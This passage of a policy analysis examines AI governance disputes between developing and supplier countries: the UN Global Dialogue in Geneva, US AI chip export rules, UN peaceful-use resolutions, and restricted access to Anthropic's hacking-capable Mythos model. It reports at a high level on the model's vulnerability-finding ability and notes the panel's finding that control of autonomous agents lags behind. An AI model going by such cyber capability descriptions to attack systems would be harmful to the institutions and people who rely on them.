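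The United Nations counted delegations from 163 countries, but practical obstacles to taking part fully were in effect a capacity condition on rule-making. In April the Group of 77 had asked what progress the organisers had made on travel support, which paragraph 11 of the resolution provides for. It had also asked them to avoid overlapping sessions, because many of its delegations are small. In Geneva the sessions on AI's opportunities and on AI divides still both ran on the first afternoon. The next day a speaker read out a statement for a colleague at an Indian research centre who could not get a visa at such short notice.

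### The Group of 77's terms

In at least six statements on the process between January 2025 and July 2026, the Group of 77 referred to national sovereignty, national circumstances, development priorities and, in July, "policy space", a state's freedom to choose its own rules and priorities. None of these statements used the phrase "technological self-determination". In May the Group said there was "no one-size-fits-all model for AI governance". One country might want an outside audit of every AI system in its hospitals, for instance, while another with three qualified auditors might start with a public register and a duty to report accidents. The Group wants both approaches to count as legitimate, so in the same statement it objected to standards that many countries cannot implement.

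In May the Group also called transparency, accountability and human oversight essential and wanted them at the centre of the Dialogue. It asked for stronger accountability for technology companies. In Geneva the Group of 77 added safeguards against bias and respect for international law to these principles, and said they "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that every country can implement them.

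This acceptance does not cover the hazards that most worry supporters of conditions on access. The Group talked about bias, jobs, rights and the environment, but it did not mention stolen models, cyberattacks or biological weapons in either statement. A government could agree to everything on the Group's list and still have no plan for keeping a dangerous model from people who would misuse it.

The Group was less consistent about the terms of technology transfer. It asked for "concessional and preferential terms" in May 2026 but not in the other five statements, and in Geneva it asked for technology transfer without specifying terms. In January the Group of 77 had wanted transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries". This wording puts the main burden on the United States, Europe and Japan, and little on China, which is the Group's largest producer of AI but counts itself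 as a developing country.

Policy space can also burden developing countries. If every state writes its own rules, a small software firm in Nairobi that sells in ten countries has ten rulebooks to follow. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the session on safety that fragmented rules are hardest on small firms, researchers and developers from low-income countries. He added that weaker states may have to align with a dominant framework that does not fit them or risk losing trade and investment. A member of the scientific panel said that fragmentation hurts developing countries most.

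Interoperability is the usual answer to differing AI rules, and speakers in Geneva gave some evidence of how hard it is to achieve. A speaker from Infosys, a large Indian technology company, said that it had tried and failed to build an AI model to translate one set of rules into another. He explained that "transparency" in an international ISO standard means that a model can be explained, whereas in the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and supplying evidence. A Japanese government adviser was more hopeful. His colleagues had compared the Hiroshima framework, a voluntary code for AI developers that began in the G7, with one from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and had found far more common ground than gaps. But voluntary codes are easier to reconcile than binding ones, and it is especially hard to reconcile regulators' decisions when one country has approved a product and another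 has rejected it.

### How governments and others ranked their priorities

Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers consulted for six months and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group of respondents to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

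Their article does not explain how the topics were ranked. Respondents may have ordered a fixed list, or somebody may have read the submissions and counted how often each topic came up. The two methods can give different rankings. For example, a ministry that wrote three pages about data centres and one firm sentence about safety would add more mentions to capacity-building than to safety, even if it thought safety more important.

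The result also counts rich and poor governments together. Suppose each of the 193 UN members had named one priority. If 100 of the Group's 134 members chose capacity-building, and the other 34 joined the 59 governments outside the Group in choosing safety, capacity-building would win by 100 to 93. It would then be true that governments ranked capacity-building first, even though they were almost evenly split. The figures may also leave out the poorest ministries, because writing a submission takes staff. Their absence would probably make support for capacity-building look weaker than it is.

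The ranking is decent evidence that governments and other participants start from different concerns. The head of the World Meteorological Organization reported a similar result from a recent survey, in which national weather services named equitable access as their main concern about AI. But the ranking is poor evidence of who supports conditions on access, because participants who rank a topic first don't necessarily want it to happen first. A charity that ranked safety first may be happy for a clinic in Malawi to get a model immediately, and a government that ranked capacity-building first may want the money for safety inspectors.

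### Who certifies that a system is safe

Paula Bogantes Zamora, a Costa Rican minister who co-chaired the session on safety, argued that those with the most computing power have more influence over which risks are measured, which benchmarks are accepted, which languages are tested and which institutions are recognised as able to certify safety. "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence," she said, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. She cited figures for 2025, when institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13, which gave the United States and China 88 per cent of the total.

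This objection goes beyond the cost of certificates, because a country could pay for testing and still have no laboratory whose results anyone abroad would accept. If an exporter required proof of safety, the country would have to buy it from the same few places that sell the models.

Her argument is partly about fairness and partly about how good the tests are. Bogantes said that models often behave less safely in languages with little digital text. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher on bias in AI, told the same session that people from the global majority often made up less than 5 per cent of a benchmark. Guatemala's health ministry may learn very little from a test run in California about how a chatbot will answer a patient who writes in K'iche'.

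Bogantes said that respect for national context must not excuse systems that cannot compare evidence or recognise one another's safeguards. Costa Rica proposed a minimum for the 2027 Dialogue: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, common incident reporting and multilingual tests. Countries would phase these in as their institutions allowed and work towards accepting one another's tests and certificates. Mutual acceptance would help the most, because the EU would then recognise a certificate issued in Costa Rica. But the EU would want to inspect the Costa Rican laboratory first, so Costa Rica would still face a capacity condition, though a narrower one.

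Pakistan's delegate made a related argument, asking that the ability to evaluate AI count as part of safety itself. "A nation cannot trust what it cannot assess," he said. If states accepted that, a country's lack of testers would be a safety problem that others should help fix, and withholding the technology would not solve it. He also warned of a few states exporting standards rather than sharing them. France wanted UN organisations to draw up common safety standards and disseminate them among states, and it called for independent evaluation of models before release. Both governments want this work done at the UN, but they would probably disagree about who should write the standards.

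### The comparison with aviation

Leonardo Cervera Navas, who spoke for the European Union as an official of its data protection supervisor, argued for common rules. He said that flying is very dangerous yet works extremely well because the same safety rules apply whether a passenger boards in Kabul or New York. He wanted states to agree on some basic safety and ethical rules for AI and apply them worldwide. The session's facilitator had opened with a different analogy, saying that countries use different plugs and voltages and travellers manage with adapters.

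Aviation provides precedents for both sides. Its international standards come from a UN agency to which nearly every state belongs, and a state that cannot comply with one may notify the others of the difference. This is close to what the Group of 77 wants. But the EU also imposed a capacity condition in 2010, when it barred every airline licensed in Afghanistan from its airspace because it judged that the Afghan authorities could not supervise them properly. The ban applied to all of the country's carriers, including any that might have been well run. Few people would call it a pretext, since a badly maintained aircraft can kill passengers and people on the ground in another country.

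The EU's ban kept Afghan airlines out of Europe but did not stop them from buying aircraft or flying them at home. If AI followed that pattern, rich states would restrict services that reach their own territory and leave other countries free to obtain models for domestic use. Supporters of conditions on access can reply that this would not work, because an attacker with a stolen model can strike from abroad without permission. The case for controlling supply is stronger when a country cannot keep a harm outside its borders. That reply is persuasive for a model that can find and exploit flaws in foreign networks, but much less so for one that reads X-rays.

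Some developing countries wanted stricter rules than the exporters did. Bangladesh called for a framework with binding legal obligations and for developing countries to have an equal voice in writing it. The United States, whose president had signed an order on the security of frontier models in June, sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. South Africa credited the Hiroshima principles, the principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the EU's AI Act with establishing a shared baseline. It called the pursuit of digital sovereignty legitimate but warned that it could produce regulatory silos.

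### Different meanings of sovereignty

The United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), which records the first afternoon's session on AI divides, shows that the Group's members differ more than their common language suggests. Brazil's technology ambassador, Eugênio Garcia, said that perhaps two countries could master every layer of AI, from chips to applications. For the rest, he described digital sovereignty as gradually reducing dependence by strengthening a few critical layers and finding more than one supplier for the others. He wanted each country to negotiate technology transfer "under favorable conditions" case by case.

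China's ambassador defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products independently, without being coerced into taking sides. A country that bought all its AI from one Chinese company could be fully sovereign by that definition, but by Garcia's it would need to reduce its dependence. China sells AI, so it has an interest in the broader definition. It also spoke of guarding "the red line of security" but did not define it.

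Algeria's minister took a harder view than either. He said a country without connectivity, trustworthy data, cybersecurity, skills and computing capacity must govern a technology it cannot fully shape, which he called dependency. He was arguing for investment, but his opening claim that there can be no meaningful AI governance without strong digital foundations is close to what a defender of capacity conditions would say. Peru's representative argued more carefully that countries like his share the values in the principles but cannot put them into practice. He said they need infrastructure, tools and technical help that address their own priorities, and he opposed a one-way transfer of ready-made governance models.

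Egypt's delegate came closest to a bargain between safety and access. He said open AI systems can narrow divides only if governance comes with them and a country has the skills and infrastructure to use them. He wanted safeguards against misuse "designed alongside openness from the outset". Egypt has tried this with Karnak, an Arabic language model that it released as open source, and it applies national guidelines to the legal, teaching and health tools that people build on the model. Those guidelines cannot bind someone who downloads Karnak in another country, but Egypt's position is good evidence that developing countries can consider safeguards without richer ones demanding them.

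Others were mainly concerned with money. The acting head of UNCTAD told the session that the world would spend close to $800 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and that least developed and lower-middle-income countries attract only 10 per cent of investment in strategic sectors such as AI, chips and clean energy. Botswana's minister, tired of advice about finding partners, asked for a global fund, as did Nepal and Bangladesh. Bangladesh also asked for "concessional pathways" to computing power and frontier technologies for the least developed countries. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* reports that officials at the closing session counted 623 existing UN capacity-building initiatives, but that only 87 involved more than one UN body and the portfolio contained far more tools and research products than training.

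Money for computing would not remove every obstacle. Lesotho's representative said that networks cover his whole country but only half the people have internet access, and that fragmented public data is a bigger barrier than computing power. In the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, Gabon's digital economy minister says that middle- and low-income economies "can't even aspire" to build AI the way large ones do, and that they need smaller systems with different sources of energy and water.

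The strongest warnings about access without safeguards came from people who work in developing countries. The founder of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, said that governments and donors hurry AI into social services without the institutions that could check it, and that this "oversight gap" hurts people, reduces trust and slows adoption. The head of a Bangladeshi civil society organisation asked what happens when AI reaches a village before skills, reliable information and safeguards do. Both concluded that local institutions need funding, and neither suggested that foreigners should hold the technology back. Their warnings still weaken the claim that rich countries raise worries about readiness only as an excuse.

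### The panel's findings and their two uses

According to the panel's preliminary report, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries. The panel also found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. One member told the Geneva session that the panel had documented 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines. The member said that their effectiveness is rarely tested, and then usually by the companies that build the systems.

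The Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, drew attention to another finding, that most states depend on AI systems they can neither inspect nor audit. Objectors see this as powerlessness, because a ministry that cannot look inside a system has to take the supplier's word for its safety until it gets the access and skills to check. The Group of 77 said in Geneva that the report confirmed many of the concerns developing countries had raised. Ethiopia's ambassador read it as recognising unequal access to AI's benefits as one of the greatest global risks, alongside misuse.

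A supporter of conditions can cite the same sentence to argue that a state unable to audit a system will not notice when it fails or is misused, and should therefore build up its oversight before it receives anything more powerful. The finding that control methods lag behind also supports a slower release. The panel makes no recommendations, so each side has to add its own view of what should follow.

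The finding that most states cannot inspect AI systems supports the objectors more than it supports a capacity condition. Those states must include some rich ones that nobody proposes to cut off. A state may also be unable to inspect a system either because it lacks experts or because the developer does not allow inspection, and training would solve only the first problem. If the developer keeps the model closed, even a country with excellent auditors would fail the test, and it would be odd to deny the country access for that reason. The panel also warned that there is no scientific guarantee that autonomous agents will follow their instructions. Because this is true in every country, it supports a rule that agents be tested before anyone gets them, rather than a condition on which countries get access.

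### The Co-Chairs' Summary

The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published their summary. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the summary stresses the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI over access alone, and notes calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity; divides in infrastructure and skills persist, so investment, cooperation and "access to relevant technologies and resources" are essential; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

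This list favours developing countries. Their main demand is one of its four areas, but safe, secure and trustworthy AI, one of the four themes in Geneva, is not. The co-chairs of the safety session had reported support for a shared minimum baseline and for independent third-party testing, but neither is among the four areas. The list also omits the bans that campaign groups wanted. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says these groups had asked the chairs to include "red lines" against, among other things, AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats.

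The four areas of convergence also leave out the developing countries' more specific requests on concessional terms, the proposed Global Fund, and whose safety certificates other states should accept. These omissions probably reflect a lack of agreement more than a lack of interest, because an area of convergence has to be something that hardly anyone disputes. The co-chairs also did not say whether safeguards or access should come first, so a government refusing to supply a model and one demanding it could both endorse all four areas without changing their positions.

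## Export controls on AI chips and the UN dispute over peaceful use

The United States had already taken a position on whether safeguards or access should come first for AI chips. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with terms that depended on the destination. The Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later, before buyers had to comply. It still matters because it set out in unusual detail what a foreign buyer had to do, so we can check how much of it was about safety.

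### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Framework, put 18 allies and partners, including Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, in the most favoured group. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence as long as they certified that they would not pass the chips on, use them for a banned purpose, or rent them to outsiders for training the most powerful models.

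The least favoured group consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 of these, including China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan. The Bureau kept its existing strict rules for this group and would refuse applications by default. All other countries were in the middle group and could buy chips up to a limit.

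No member of the Group of 77 was in the top group. The middle group included Bangladesh, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, but also Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, so the division did not follow wealth. The Bureau gave two criteria for the top group. A government had to have measures against diversion, meaning the resale or smuggling of chips to forbidden buyers. The country also had to be a place where firms would use advanced AI to serve the "common national security and foreign policy interests" of the United States and its partners. Because the second criterion covered foreign policy as well as security, a country could not meet it just by improving its customs service. It could not easily change its foreign policy to suit the United States, and many members of the Group of 77 would refuse on principle.

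### What Kenya could have bought

The Bureau measured chips by "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is a chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip at the time, does about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840. The limits for Kenya would have worked out as follows.

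| Route | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | Buy directly from the exporter and certify the year's total |
| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | Apply with a purchase order |
| The same, with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 | Kenya's government commits itself to protecting the chips |
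| One validated data-centre company, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | Pass a security review, with an arrangement between the two governments |

A university in Nairobi that wanted 1,000 H100s would not have needed a licence. A telecoms company that wanted 20,000 would have needed one, and the Bureau would have presumed approval. If a second company had then applied for 35,000, the two companies' orders would have totalled 871 million TPP, 81 million over the national limit. The Bureau could have licensed about 29,900 of the second company's chips, and its policy was to refuse the rest.

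The exception for small orders did not cover sales through distributors. A college in Malawi that bought eight chips from a reseller in Johannesburg could therefore have needed a licence when a much larger university buying direct did not. The Bureau was trying to track where chips ended up, which is harder when they pass through a distributor, but buyers in poor countries are the most likely to need one.

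### The security requirements

The second Kenyan company could have got its remaining chips by becoming a "validated end user". Its data centres would have had to meet the standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. They would have needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and the main server areas could not have had windows. The company would also have had to vet its staff, log how customers used the machines, track chips in transit and pass an audit every year.

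A company could in principle meet these published safety conditions, but they were also capacity conditions. The auditor had to be accredited by an American government programme and to have already certified a cloud provider at the programme's highest level. A Kenyan firm would probably have had to bring in an auditor from abroad, and Costa Rica's minister later complained in Geneva about this dependence.

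Other requirements had less to do with physical security. The company had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from firms based in China or the other embargoed countries. The Bureau could defend this as a precaution against hidden access, but it would also have taken customers from Huawei. The company also needed its government to have an arrangement with the US government. If either government cancelled the arrangement, the company could lose its status however good its security was.

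American and allied cloud companies could apply once for permission to build in most of the world, provided they kept no more than 25 per cent of their computing power outside the favoured group and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. An American company with this approval could therefore have opened a large data centre in Nairobi, and kept control of the chips, while a Kenyan competitor waited for its own approval and for the American and Kenyan governments to agree.

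### The American reasons

The Bureau's main concern was that chips would be diverted to China. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy restricted chips. It also worried about theft of a model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief can copy and send anywhere instantly. It argued that a terrorist group that obtained them might have the model's full abilities permanently. The Framework restricted exports of the most advanced weights as well as chips.

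The military argument, which dated from the first chip controls in October 2022, was that armed forces and intelligence services could use advanced AI to design weapons, make faster decisions in battle and track citizens. The Bureau added that advanced models might help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons. Many governments share that fear, which concerns harm to third parties in any country.

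But the Bureau also wrote that national security requires the United States to keep its technological lead in AI, and no buyer can meet that requirement through physical security.

The Bureau limited validated companies to computing power about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. An Indian data centre with flawless security would still have been a generation behind, and it would have needed separate permission to train a frontier model. A Belgian company could have bought as many chips as it wanted without any security measures. Supporters of the Framework can reply that smuggling is harder in Belgium, which is a fair reason for some difference in treatment but does not explain why better security could never close the gap.

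The Framework was therefore mainly a tool of US rivalry with China, though it included a real safety condition. A middle-group company could gain more access by meeting security requirements, but only up to a limit set by US foreign policy. The aims of safety and rivalry overlap, since American officials regard a Chinese military with more computing power as a danger in itself. For a government in Nairobi or Dhaka that takes no side between Washington and Beijing, however, that is a danger to the United States and its allies. It gives such a government less reason to accept limits than the risk that someone could steal a model and use it to help attack any country.

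### The objections of India and others

India had more reason to object than most. In 2018 the United States had moved it into the group of countries with the easiest access to sensitive American technology under a separate licensing rule, so it might have expected the same standing for AI chips. The uniform limit of 50,000 H100s was also low for a country of India's size. It came to one chip for every 28,000 Indians, while Fiji, with fewer than a million people, had the same limit. Indian companies could have far exceeded the limit by becoming validated, but only if their government reached an arrangement with Washington.

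Rich countries complained too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) attributes the 2025 policy change partly to protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), the Bureau announced on 13 May 2025 that the Commerce Department had begun to rescind the Framework, two days before exporters would have had to comply with most of it. The Bureau issued guidance on preventing diversion, also on 13 May, so it was dropping the ranking of countries and the national limits but was still concerned about China.

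### The rules in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set terms in January 2026 for selling some advanced chips to China. Sellers must screen customers to prevent unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026). They may ship to China and Macau no more than half the quantity of a product that they ship to users in the United States. A seller that shipped 400,000 of a chip to American users could therefore ship up to 200,000 to China and Macau. Sales to China also must not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. The customer screening is a safety condition, while the quantity limit protects America's lead and changes with American sales, regardless of the level of danger.

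The current rule, dated 19 November 2026, formally removed most of the Framework, which had remained in law but unenforced for a year and a half. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule restores licence requirements for three older groups of countries. In January 2025, those groups included Armenia, Azerbaijan and Bahrain (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). The new rule adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, believes they carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. India and Kenya are in none of these groups, so they no longer face a national limit, and ordinary purchases there need no licence.

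Buyers in the five added countries are exempt from the licence if they are American companies or have an American parent, although the exporter must report the sale. Two data centres in São Paulo with the same guards and logs would therefore face different rules if only one had an American owner. The United States can argue that its courts have more power over an American parent company, which makes diversion easier to punish. But the exemption is hard to reconcile with the "non-discriminatory business environment" that the General Assembly called for in July 2024 with American support.

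The rule also covers remote use. An exporter anywhere needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 760 H100s. A data centre in Nairobi could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese firm without triggering the requirement, but not 800. Splitting the chips between two sites that it runs as one system would not avoid the limit. The rule reduces Kenya's sovereignty, as China's ambassador defined the term in Geneva, because access to American chips now depends partly on how much computing power a Kenyan company sells to Chinese ones.

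Johnson sees the tighter controls as a sign of growing concern about hacking and biological weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the narrower purpose of stopping buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. On that account, the rule is even further from a safety condition than the Framework, which at least specified the security measures that would allow a Brazilian company to get more chips.

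### The resolutions on peaceful use

Developing countries can cite a series of UN resolutions against such controls, but China drafted them. The General Assembly adopted the first, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, in 2021 and further versions in 2022, 2024 and 2026.

In the 2024 version, the UN General Assembly recognised an "inalienable right of all States" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment and technology for peaceful purposes. This echoes the bargain in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The Assembly noted with concern the "undue and increasing restrictions on exports" to member states, especially developing ones. It also objected to states imposing unlawful unilateral measures through "non-proliferation control arrangements", the groups in which supplier countries coordinate their export rules.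 It said that proliferation dangers are best handled through universal agreements that states negotiate together.

The Assembly's actual request was milder. It urged states to promote peaceful cooperation "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations", and not to keep restrictions incompatible with the obligations they have undertaken. No treaty obliges the United States to sell AI chips, so it could vote for that paragraph without changing its export controls. The Assembly also said that states should not abuse the right to peaceful use to pursue proliferation.

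The 2024 text does not mention AI or chips, but China connects it to both. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, welcomed the fourth resolution in December 2026, citing the rapid development of AI and a widening technology gap between North and South (万 and 曹, 2026, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*). He said the resolution reflected developing countries' legitimate demands, and condemned the abuse of export controls to build a technological "iron curtain". China has its own interest in the dispute because it is the main target of the chip controls. A ministry spokeswoman quoted in Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) called carrying out the resolution a priority of the Global Security Initiative, China's programme for international security.

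### Do the controls hold back development?

Applied to chips, the resolution's complaint concerns both procedure and breadth. The United States wrote the Framework alone, and although foreigners could comment, the rule took formal effect before the comment period ended. A rule aimed at weapons laboratories also covers hospitals and weather services, because all three can use the same chips.

Defenders of controls reply that states have a duty to keep them. Security Council resolution 1540, binding on all states since 2004, requires effective export controls on goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and its definition of these goods includes relevant items on a country's own control list. The resolution supports controls on technology that could help someone make such weapons, but it is a weaker defence of a national limit on ordinary data centres, because a government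 can partly define its own duty by adding chips to its list.

They also argue that most trade continues as before. The Bureau of Industry and Security designed the Framework to leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected. The Framework put no new limits on open-weight models or on using American models over the internet.

For the poorest countries, this second reply is largely right. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, a vulnerable state could buy between 370 and 1,100 H100s with an even share of the opening budget of the UN's proposed Global Fund for AI. The Framework let a single buyer import more than that each year without a licence. Malawi would have run out of money, and probably electricity, long before it reached an American limit. The complaint is stronger for Brazil, India, Indonesia and Malaysia, which have companies that could build at a scale where the limits or licences matter.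 Poorer countries may also be affected indirectly, since a start-up in Malawi that rents computing power from a larger neighbour depends on what the neighbour can buy.

### What the votes show

The UN General Assembly adopted the first resolution on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The vote in December 2024 was 105 to 53, with 24 abstentions. China's foreign ministry said the 2026 version also passed with a large majority, but did not give figures.

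The number of votes against did not fall between 2021 and 2024. The 27 extra votes in favour equal the combined fall in abstentions, from 32 to 24, and in states that did not vote, from 30 to 11. Some of the increase may be due to timing, because the first vote took place on Christmas Eve.

The totals also show that the Group of 77 did not vote as a bloc. Even if every vote in favour came from the Group, 56 of its 134 members did not support the 2021 text and 29 did not support the 2024 one. The 2021 figure must be somewhat higher, because the sponsors listed by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) include Russia and Belarus, which are not members. The list also includes Algeria, Cuba, Ethiopia and Pakistan, but not Bangladesh, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria or South Africa.

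A government that did not vote for the resolution did not necessarily support American controls. India and South Africa belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which supplier states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, and Brazil belongs to a similar group for nuclear exports. The resolution criticises the use of such groups to block trade, so these countries have a reason for caution even if they dislike limits on chips. Others may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington, or may have been absent. Similarly, a vote in favour had few drawbacks and need not mean support for China's position on chips.

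States' votes probably depend more on a text's wording than on its principle. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a call for a non-discriminatory business environment without a vote. Five months later, when it criticised export restrictions directly, 53 states voted against. AI governance has since become divisive too. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a text affirming the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. At least 55 members of the Group of 77 did not vote for that text either. The Group can agree to ask for finance, skills and technology, but many of its members withhold support when a vote means opposing the countries that supply them.

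## Restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

In 2026 the dispute spread from chips to the models that run on them. In April, Anthropic, an American AI company, limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations it chose, because the model was so good at hacking. In June the US government ordered the company to cut foreigners off from two newer models. Neither decision singled out developing countries, and rich allies of the United States lost access too. But India spent months asking for a tool its officials wanted for defending the country's banks and payment systems.

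### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview reads and reasons about computer code very well. Anthropic did not build it for hacking, but someone who fully understands a program can often see how to break it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

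Attackers can use such flaws to break in, so Anthropic kept the model off general sale. On 7 April it launched Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start on fixing them. It named 11 partners, all headquartered in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in free use.

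Anthropic restricted access mainly to prevent harm to third parties, since cheap and frequent cyberattacks could hurt hospitals, banks and power grids anywhere. A hospital in Nairobi has as much interest in that aim as one in Boston. But Anthropic also wrote that the new abilities made it more important for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. That aim is closer to the reasoning behind the chip controls, and it gives a country outside the alliance little reason to accept being left out.

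The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had access too. ThePrint's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that the model solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take human professionals about 20 hours.

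ThePrint cites a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users reached Mythos through an outside vendor's systems on the day of the announcement. Anthropic said it had found no effect on its own systems. The episode is a good argument for security requirements, but it also shows that limiting a model to a small, mostly American group does not by itself keep the model secure.

### India's request

No Indian bank, company or government agency was among the first partners. On 23 April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called in the heads of the banks and described the threat as "unprecedented". The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's main payment system, was already seeking early access with a few banks, as Manikandan and Gopakumar reported for Reuters on 22 April.

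One of their sources doubted that it would succeed, because Anthropic kept Mythos on tightly controlled servers in the United States. Since 2018 India's central bank has required payment companies to store transaction data only on servers in India, so the two sides' security rules conflicted. The conflict was perhaps only partial, since a bank could send its code abroad for checking without sending customers' records, but it would be harder to test a live payment system without sending data abroad.

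Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, also complained, saying on 21 April that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology", according to Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misuse. He argued for wider access to avoid distorting competition, whereas the Indian authorities were mainly worried about attacks.

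### The defenders' problem

A country that cannot get a hacking tool for its own defence may still face attackers who have that tool or an equally good one. In India, for example, many people rely on a few linked public systems. These include Aadhaar, the national digital identity system; the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which handles over 18 billion transactions a month; and systems that let people share their financial data between institutions and store their health records.

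Kazim Rizvi, founder of the Indian think tank The Dialogue, told ThePrint that a model like Mythos could find "mediocre flaws" in several connected systems within hours and combine them, so it would not need to find one catastrophic flaw in Aadhaar. Defenders could search for these combinations first if they had the same model. Otherwise, they would have to rely on weaker models and human experts, who are scarce everywhere.

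Project Glasswing protects India to some extent. Indian servers run Linux, and Indians use the same browsers as everyone else, so a fix by a partner in California also protects a bank in Mumbai once the bank installs it. But none of the named partners had any reason to check the software India wrote for its own identity and payment systems.

The fixes can also create a short-term danger, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. According to figures ThePrint cites from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to under a day in 2026. On 26 April India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, told organisations to install critical fixes within 24 hours. State banks and government departments don't usually work that fast. A programme that makes common software safer for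 everyone could therefore leave institutions that are slow to install fixes more exposed for a few weeks after each batch.

The head start is also temporary. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. On that forecast, a bank that joined in April had 8 to 14 months to find its own flaws before such models became common, while one that joined in December would have at most six and possibly none.

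Access alone would not have solved the problem, however. By 22 May the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) explains that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and fix them. If an Indian state bank had received Mythos in April, it might have found 500 flaws and had enough engineers to fix 50. The flaws would exist whether or not the bank knew about them, so the shortage of engineers is a better argument for sending help along with the model than for withholding it, though a supporter of capacity conditions could conclude that the bank was not ready.

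### Foreign partners in June

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, a safety condition in the strict sense. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would be catastrophic to lose, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

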